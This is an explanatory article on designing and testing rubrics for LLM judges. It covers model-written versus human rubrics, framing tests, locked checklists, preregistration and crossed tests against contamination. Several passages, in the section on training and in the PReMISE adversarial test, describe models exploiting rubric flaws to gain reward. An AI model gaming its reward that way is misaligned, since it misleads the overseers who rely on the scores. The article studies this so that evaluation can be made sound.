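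A harmful criterion can also be easier to recognise from responses than from its wording. In a test for *Rubrics on Trial*, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to each rubric, and two other models tried to identify the better rubric. When they compared the rubric texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 38–72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 15–36%, depending on the benchmark. When they compared responses written to satisfy each rubric, accuracy rose to 73–91% for DeepSeek and 65–77% for Gemini.

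This comparison can make a criterion look more valuable than it is. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a question asks which number is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. If a model edits a good two-step answer to violate the criterion, it may delete the whole explanation, which makes the criterion look valuable. Their system therefore also starts from a strong answer that explains the choice in one step. Splitting that explanation in two doesn't improve it, so the system rejects the criterion. Without this second comparison, average accuracy on the nine sets fell from 79.2% to 76.1%.

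### Model-written and human rubrics

A larger difference appears between rubrics by models and rubrics by people. *RubricBench* measured how often judges chose the answer that people preferred when they used no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
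| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Having the judges write more criteria didn't help much. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human criteria, but only about 57% even with 32 generated rubrics.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. The model apparently wrote its rubric without checking whether the question could be answered as asked.

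The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. The researchers deliberately kept difficult examples, including pairs in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted, which helps explain why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. On the easier RewardBench chat pairs, GLM-4.7-Flash agreed with the label 87% of the time without a rubric, so even a perfect rubric could add only 13 percentage points.

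People and models both wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, so the gap also isn't evidence about whether rubric writers should see responses. *Rubricon*, which does use responses, reached only 59.8% on the same benchmark with rubrics written by GPT-5.1, even though that figure leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores. A different model applied the rubrics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but access to sample responses doesn't seem to have closed most of the gap.

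Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested generated rubrics in a different way. If a generated rubric captures what experts care about, a response that improves under it should also improve under the expert rubric. In October 2026 they published a test of this on 105 HealthBench questions. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then made the smallest edits it could so that each answer would meet, or fail, every criterion in one rubric. The researchers measured the effect on the other rubric:

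transfer = (net number of criteria that changed in the intended direction) / (number that could have changed)

For example, if an answer fails ten expert criteria, and the edited version meets three of those but fails one that the original met, the transfer is (3 − 1)/10, or 20%.

| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Lost 55–70% of the expert criteria it had met |
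| Fail every expert criterion | Lost 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Meet every generated criterion | Gained 11% of the missing expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, with no clear gain for the other two |
| Meet every expert criterion | Clear gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

Generated rubrics were therefore much better at detecting deterioration than at guiding improvement. Part of this asymmetry may come from the edits, since an answer that fails every criterion in one rubric is likely to be bad by almost any standard, while a good answer can improve in many unrelated ways. But the pattern was similar when edits targeted one criterion at a time. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed, in 82–87% of cases no expert criterion improved. When it removed something that had met a generated criterion, in 47–57% of cases no expert criterion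 got worse.

Difficulty filtering keeps the criteria that models fail, and in this test those were the least connected to the experts' criteria. Filtering these rubrics might make them more difficult while moving them further from what doctors consider important. But the expert rubrics are imperfect, and some of the unmatched criteria may describe real faults that the doctors overlooked. When Skalnes and colleagues compared doctors' own answers with deliberately poor ones, the expert rubrics scored the doctors' answers higher only about 60% of the time.

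### How rubric flaws pass into a trained model

A flawed rubric does more damage in training than in a single evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. *Rubrics on Trial* illustrates this with a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A correct answer without the style features scores 1/3 and a wrong answer with them scores 2/3, so a model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

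*Chasing the Tail* uses a standard result to describe how strongly training favours high scores. In the ideal case:

probability after training ∝ (probability before training) × exp(score / β)

The smaller the constant β, the further training can move the model from its original behaviour. Suppose two correct answers to the tick question are equally likely before training, but only the first begins by restating the question. If a useless criterion gives 20% of the points for restating it, the first answer scores 1.0 and the second 0.8. With β at 0.1, training makes the first answer exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. With β at 0.05, the ratio is about 55.

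Scoring errors near the top of the scale matter most. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 1.0 by a factor about 148 times larger than for an answer that scores 0.5. A bad answer that wrongly gets 1.0 will therefore become far more common, while one that wrongly gets 0.5 has little effect if better answers exist.

This is why Zhang and colleagues revise their rubrics using pairs of strong responses. For pairs of relatively good answers, their prompt-only rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubrics revised with four strong pairs matched it 49.2% of the time. Ties count as errors, so some of the improvement may reflect fewer ties. For weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%.

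In longer training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with prompt-only rubrics, or with rubrics revised using a single pair, improved at first, but then their win rates and scores on experts' criteria both fell. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens when a model keeps gaining points by exploiting flaws in the reward. The decline came much later with rubrics revised using four varied pairs.

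Inspecting a rubric before training may not reveal such flaws, since even natural-looking edits can shift a judge's preferences.

Training on generated rubrics can still produce real gains. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on *Rubricon*'s rubrics, and its score on 500 new HealthBench questions, graded with doctors' criteria, rose by 20.5% relative to its starting score. The difference between the models may partly explain why Skalnes and colleagues found only small gains. Qwen3.5-9B is small and probably had more basic faults, which generated and expert rubrics are both likely to cover. The faults left in GPT-5.6 Terra's answers may be more specific, so a generated rubric would be less likely to identify the same ones as a doctor. *Rubricon* also had an expert-written answer for each training question, whereas the rubrics in the transfer test came from the questions alone.

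## How to test for framing effects and protect a rubric from the responses it grades

An evaluator can test for framing effects by having the judge score the same responses under several versions of the rubric. These tests won't show whether model responses have shaped the rubric. To guard against that, the evaluator has to control what the rubric writer sees or compare rubrics written from different models' responses.

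### Testing the wording

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt | Random variation | Errors the judge makes every time | One run |
| Negate each criterion | Contradictions and a lean towards yes or no | A fault the judge overlooks under both wordings | One run, plus checking the negations |
| Reorder the criteria or score levels | Position bias | Misreadings that don't depend on order | One run per order |
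| Paraphrase each criterion | Sensitivity to word choice | Misreadings that all the paraphrases share | One run per paraphrase, plus checking the meaning |
| Reverse the meaning, or plant a fault in the response | A judge that ignores the criterion | Faults unlike the planted ones | One run, plus writing and checking the edits |

For reordering, a balanced set of orders gives each option every position equally often.

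The evaluator should repeat every version, not just the original, because some versions make a judge less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave news summaries the same score on 90.2% of exact repeats with the normal scale and 86.6% with the reversed scale. Scores matched 65.0% of the time across the two scales, so random variation could explain only about a third of the mismatches.

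A judge fails the negation test if it ignores the criterion, but also if it only overlooks the word "not". Reversing the criterion's meaning without using "not" helps to distinguish these two failures. For example, the evaluator could replace "recommends smothering the tick with petroleum jelly" with "warns against smothering the tick with petroleum jelly", and apply both versions to responses that clearly do one or the other. A response that never mentions petroleum jelly meets neither version, a problem that may also have affected the reversed HealthBench criteria of Bagaria and colleagues.

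A test should include both responses edited to violate the rubric and responses edited to satisfy it, since a judge may be good at grading only one kind. In one test with *Judge Reliability Harness*, judges read logs of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 15 of the 16 logs edited to satisfy the rubric, but only 11 of the 16 edited to violate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 12 of the first group and 14 of the second. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 logs edited to violate the rubric before the test, partly because the model that wrote them resisted producing harmful content.

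Small tests like these can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. The same tool's other tests used ten items each. A judge that passes all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 items and no failures, the limit falls to about 3%.

An evaluator with a small budget could start by testing criteria that call for an overall impression. When Kim and colleagues reversed the scale for news summaries, six of seven judges changed most on coherence or relevance, and least on whether the summary's claims followed from the article. This is only a rough guide, because safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

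The evaluator should report the range of scores across the versions. Suppose two models get these results:

| Version | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 68% | +4 |
| Negated, with verdicts converted back | 66% | 63% | +3 |
| First paraphrase | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| Second paraphrase | 70% | 71% | −1 |

A scores between 66% and 75%, and B between 63% and 71%. The overlap between these ranges doesn't by itself put the ranking in doubt. Under the first three versions, A's score varies by 9 points, but its lead stays between 3 and 5 points because B's score moves with it. Only the second paraphrase reverses the order. The range of A's lead, from −1 to +5 points, is therefore more informative than the two separate ranges.

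Someone should approve every paraphrase before the judge runs, so that the results can't influence which ones count. Otherwise, an evaluator who has seen the results might decide that the second paraphrase had changed the meaning after all. The report should also give the number of versions, since a range tends to widen as the evaluator adds more.

With 10 criteria, 200 responses and a separate call for each verdict, each version takes 2,000 calls. The evaluator can run all the versions on a sample of 50 responses, then run only one or two versions on the full set. Averaging two versions can also improve accuracy. When Kim and colleagues averaged scores from the normal and reversed scales, agreement with human ratings of individual responses rose in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. Most of the gains were between 0.01 and 0.02 in correlation. They compared the average of two runs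 with a single run, so part of the gain may come from averaging any two runs.

A rubric can pass all these tests and still reward the wrong thing. *PReMISE* (2026) therefore includes an adversarial test, in which one model reads the rubric and writes responses designed to exploit it. A judge scores them, and a separate verifier checks whether each high-scoring response is good. The verifier isn't given the score or the strategy behind the response.

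### Fixing one specification

Another approach is to settle on one version of the rubric and stop the judge from reinterpreting it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, do this with a method called RULERS:

1. A language model converts the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped by trait, with rules about the evidence each item needs. Software stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The judge uses the same checklist for every response.
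2. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2, for absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes supporting passages. Software checks that the quotations really appear in the response.
3. A statistical model learns from 200 human-scored responses how to turn the trait scores into a final score. It then adjusts the scores to match the spread of the human ones.

A trait's score depends on the share of available points it receives. If five items get 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1, the trait receives 6 of 10 points, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The quotation check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't catch cases where a judge quotes a real sentence and misunderstands it.

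Calibration can improve agreement with people on its own, so Hong and colleagues also calibrated a judge that simply read the rubric and gave a score. The table shows weighted kappa with human scores for GPT-4o-mini:

| Material | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
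| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Text generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

RULERS did much better than calibration alone on the two sets of essays, but its advantage on summaries was about the size of the statistical error. When only 100 human-scored summaries were available for calibration, direct scoring did slightly better than RULERS.

Hong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini a reordered rubric and a paraphrased one. They report that RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable, while methods that rely on the raw rubric shifted more. They say they reversed the criteria, but their example reverses the score levels, so it isn't clear which they tested.

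Kappa can also stay the same when individual scores change, if some move towards the human scores and others move away. Calibration can hide a change too. If a paraphrase made the judge score every response one point lower, calibrating under that paraphrase would cancel the effect. That helps an evaluator who has 200 human scores, but it doesn't show that the judge applies both wordings the same way.

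The evidence for the lock itself is modest. Without it, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 across the four datasets, and the estimates were noisy. When the researchers converted each rubric three times, nearly every checklist item had support in the original, but for some rubrics the kind of evidence the items required varied widely between conversions. The lock preserves whichever checklist the evaluator generated, along with any flaws in the source rubric. RULERS also used about 3.4 times as many tokens per argumentative essay as direct scoring.

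A learned combination of several judges' scores can offer similar protection. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) simulated judges that became harsher, more generous or more reluctant to use extreme scores. A plain average of ten judges became up to 40% worse at predicting preferences, while learned combinations stayed fairly stable. But the simulated distortions never changed the order of a judge's scores, and rewording a real rubric can. The "human" preferences also came from a language model playing different people.

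### Flagging individual verdicts

A range across versions describes the whole evaluation but doesn't show which verdicts to check by hand. Ba, Mancenido and Pan's *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) introduces SCUR, a method for finding those verdicts when a panel of judges chooses between two answers. On two of the paper's five benchmarks, five judges made each choice under six conditions, which combined two answer orders with three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one, and one that asked for evidence first.

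SCUR looks for three warning signs:

- Uncertainty (*u*): the panel as a whole only slightly favours one answer.
- Mismatch (*m*): a judge is unsure, or its confidence conflicts with what the other judges' choices predict.
- Sensitivity (*s*): the judges' preferences change with the order or the rubric.

The method converts each sign into a percentile by comparing the item with a set of other items, which needs no human labels. It then combines them:

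risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − m)(1 − s))^(1/3)

For one item, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gave a risk of 0.794. None was extreme, but together they were high enough to flag the verdict for review. Three of the five judges had chosen the wrong answer.

SCUR can also flag a unanimous verdict. In a comparison from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, all 17 judges chose the answer that the human voter had rejected. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but the judges' preferences were more sensitive to answer order than almost any others in the comparison set, so SCUR put the risk at 0.967.

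Across the five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong about 27% of the time. In the half with the lowest SCUR risk scores, 14.7% were wrong. The best simpler measure, which uses only the panel's average uncertainty, had a 17.4% error rate in its own lowest-risk half. An evaluator could automatically accept the half that SCUR scores as least risky and send the rest to people, but about one in seven accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

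These results provide little evidence about rubric changes. Two benchmarks had no altered conditions, and Chatbot Arena had only the swapped order. The two with altered rubrics had 83 and 40 test items. On the larger one, SCUR beat the best simpler measure by about one verdict in the accepted half. SCUR also needs the judges' probabilities for each answer, which some model providers don't supply. If every judge makes the same mistake under every condition, SCUR will rate the verdict as safe.

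### Freezing the criteria before scoring

An evaluator can limit how much responses influence a rubric by dividing the prompts into a development set and a test set. The rubric's writer reads responses to the development prompts and revises the criteria freely. The evaluator then freezes the rubric before collecting and scoring responses to the test prompts, much as an employer might commit to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's sex.

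The two sets should contain different prompts as well as different responses. If the tick question appeared in both, a petroleum jelly criterion written from one response would carry over to the same model's next response. Splitting the prompts widens the margin of error, by about 20% if an evaluator sets aside 60 of 200 prompts for development and tests on the other 140.

Splitting prompts doesn't work when every prompt has its own criteria, as in HealthBench. In that case, the rubric writer can write the criteria from the prompt alone or read responses by models that aren't being compared.

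*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to make a freeze verifiable. Three models read descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as one where a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. They had to work out the rules, state them precisely, make predictions and review their own work. Before collecting data for each world, Zhang put the predictions, pass/fail criteria, prompts and judging scripts in one file. The file carried its own hash, and software rejected any later edit that didn't match it. Zhang put any correction in a new version with its own hash and kept the original available.

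Two LLM judges applied the criteria, and a person reviewed their disagreements if the judges differed on more than 25% of outputs. Zhang found that judges that were reliable for one world were not necessarily reliable for another. Freezing the criteria doesn't make a judge better at applying them.

A hash also lets an evaluator keep a rubric private for a while, so developers can't train on it. The evaluator publishes the hash before testing and the rubric afterwards, and anyone can then check that the two match.

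### Changes to a registered plan

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied a similar approach to a much larger evaluation. It tested whether scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps, change its scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rubrics and main analyses publicly before collecting data, and the final analysis covered 60,112 responses by six models. The paper logs where the evaluation departed from the plan, including these changes:

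| Plan | What changed |
|---|---|
| Use one set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear | The questions tested factual knowledge, so Gringras added new ones and kept the originals as a control |
| Test five models | Gringras added a sixth, Mistral Large 2 |
| Allow longer outputs for scaffolded runs | A configuration error gave every run the shorter limit |
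| Use a statistical model with a separate effect for each test case | Gringras used a simpler regression that allows for repeated cases |
| Try roughly 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses | Gringras ran 18 main and 384 exploratory ones |

The sycophancy questions show why a plan needs room for corrections. One of them asked whether the model used self-attention, a standard component of language models. Following the plan and keeping these questions as the measure of sycophancy would have produced a meaningless result.

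The log also lets readers check whether a change affected the conclusions. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build much of the evaluation software. With Opus included, a scaffold that splits a question into parts and combines the answers lowered the safety score by 7.3 percentage points. Without Opus, the drop was 5.6 points, so the main finding held. Two other scaffolds lowered the score by 0.8 points each with Opus included, but those effects were no longer statistically significant when it was excluded.

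Registering the scoring method also mattered, because someone free to choose it afterwards could have reached very different conclusions. Gringras calculated that replacing the LLM judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

But registration doesn't guarantee that the test material is new. The plan for a follow-up experiment called for new questions, but all 600 that Gringras used were also in the main dataset. A hash of the rubric would not have revealed the overlap, because it doesn't cover the questions.

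### Why a frozen rubric can still be contaminated

A freeze shows when the criteria stopped changing, but not what the writer had seen before then. Suppose a doctor spends a month reading one chatbot's answers, then writes a rubric from the prompts alone and freezes it. The doctor will probably remember the chatbot's usual mistakes and write criteria for them. A model that makes different mistakes will have an advantage, even though the doctor never saw the responses that the rubric grades.

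The size of the advantage depends on how consistently a model behaves. In the earlier example of a rubric built partly from model A's failures, fresh responses removed only 4 of the 20 points of bias when A's old and new verdicts had a correlation of 0.8.

An LLM can carry over similar knowledge from its training data, which may include answers by earlier models. It may also describe its own style as good writing. A prompt-only instruction can't remove this influence, and evaluators usually can't inspect the training data. Using rubric writers from several model families would make the rubric less dependent on one family's habits, but the families may share some habits.

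### The crossed test

The evaluator can measure much of this influence by writing one rubric from A's development responses and another from B's, then scoring both models' test responses with each rubric. Suppose this gives:

| Rubric | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from A's responses | 50% | 70% | −20 |
| Written from B's responses | 70% | 50% | +20 |

The ranking depends on whose responses shaped the rubric. An evaluator with only the first rubric would report a large win for B. The effect of exposure, the first lead minus the second, is −40 points, so each rubric disadvantaged the model whose responses its writer had read.

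Averaging the scores from the two rubrics gives both models 60%, but this doesn't prove they are equally good, because the two biases may not be the same size. A fair conclusion is that this evaluation can't rank them. If A instead led by 12 points under its own rubric and by 6 under B's, the responses would still have influenced the scores, but A would win under both rubrics.

Two writers who read the same responses may still produce different criteria, so one rubric per model isn't enough to separate this influence from ordinary differences between rubrics. If three rubrics written from A's responses put A 25 points behind B, level with B, and 15 points ahead, a 20-point gap between one of them and a rubric written from B's responses would mean little. The evaluator needs several rubrics per model, written with the same instructions and amount of time, and should compare the gap between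 the two groups with the variation within each.

The crossed test can't reveal what both groups of writers missed. If neither A nor B ever recommends burning a tick off, it's possible that neither rubric will penalise it, and a third model that recommends it would lose no points. Adding a prompt-only rubric may expose some omissions. The crossed test also takes much more work as models are added. Five models with one rubric from each require 25 sets of scores instead of 5. With that many models, it may take less work to write one rubric from the responses of models outside the comparison and run the crossed test only on the closest pair.

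### Correcting a frozen rubric

Freezing a rubric locks in its mistakes. If the test responses contain dangerous advice that no criterion covers, ignoring it would make the evaluation less useful. The evaluator can correct the rubric without hiding the responses' influence by dating and explaining each amendment, rescoring every response, and publishing the results under both versions.

For example, suppose the frozen tick rubric gives 5 points for tweezers and 3 for listing symptoms, and has no penalties. Both models describe the tweezers correctly and leave out the symptoms. A also recommends petroleum jelly, and B also recommends burning the tick off:

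| Version of the rubric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| First amendment: −4 for recommending petroleum jelly | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Second amendment: −4 for recommending any harmful removal method | 12.5% | 12.5% |

An evaluator who stopped at the first amendment and published only that result would report a 50-point lead for B. Publishing the frozen result as well would show readers that the whole lead came from one criterion added late. The second amendment treats the models alike, but the evaluator might not have thought of it without reading B's answer as closely as A's.

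Rescoring every response matters because an amendment can change the scores of responses that seemed unrelated to it. If the two versions produce different rankings, the amended rubric may well be the better measure of quality, but the evaluator wrote it after seeing the results, so a fresh set of prompts can test whether its ranking holds. An evaluator who can't assemble another full set could keep a small part of the test set unread for this purpose.

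### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can't assess these safeguards without knowing how the evaluator used them. A report should include:

- the full rubric, the judge's prompt and the exact version of the judge
- who or what wrote the criteria, and which models' responses the writer had seen, including earlier versions of the tested models
- whether anyone added, removed or reweighted criteria because of how models scored
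- the date of the freeze and of every amendment, with results before and after
- whether the judge assessed the criteria together or separately, and in what order
- the number of rubric versions tested, the judge's consistency on exact repeats, and the range of each score and lead
- how often the judge agreed with people, and what instructions those people had
- any tested model, or close relative of one, that also wrote criteria, judged responses or helped to build the evaluation
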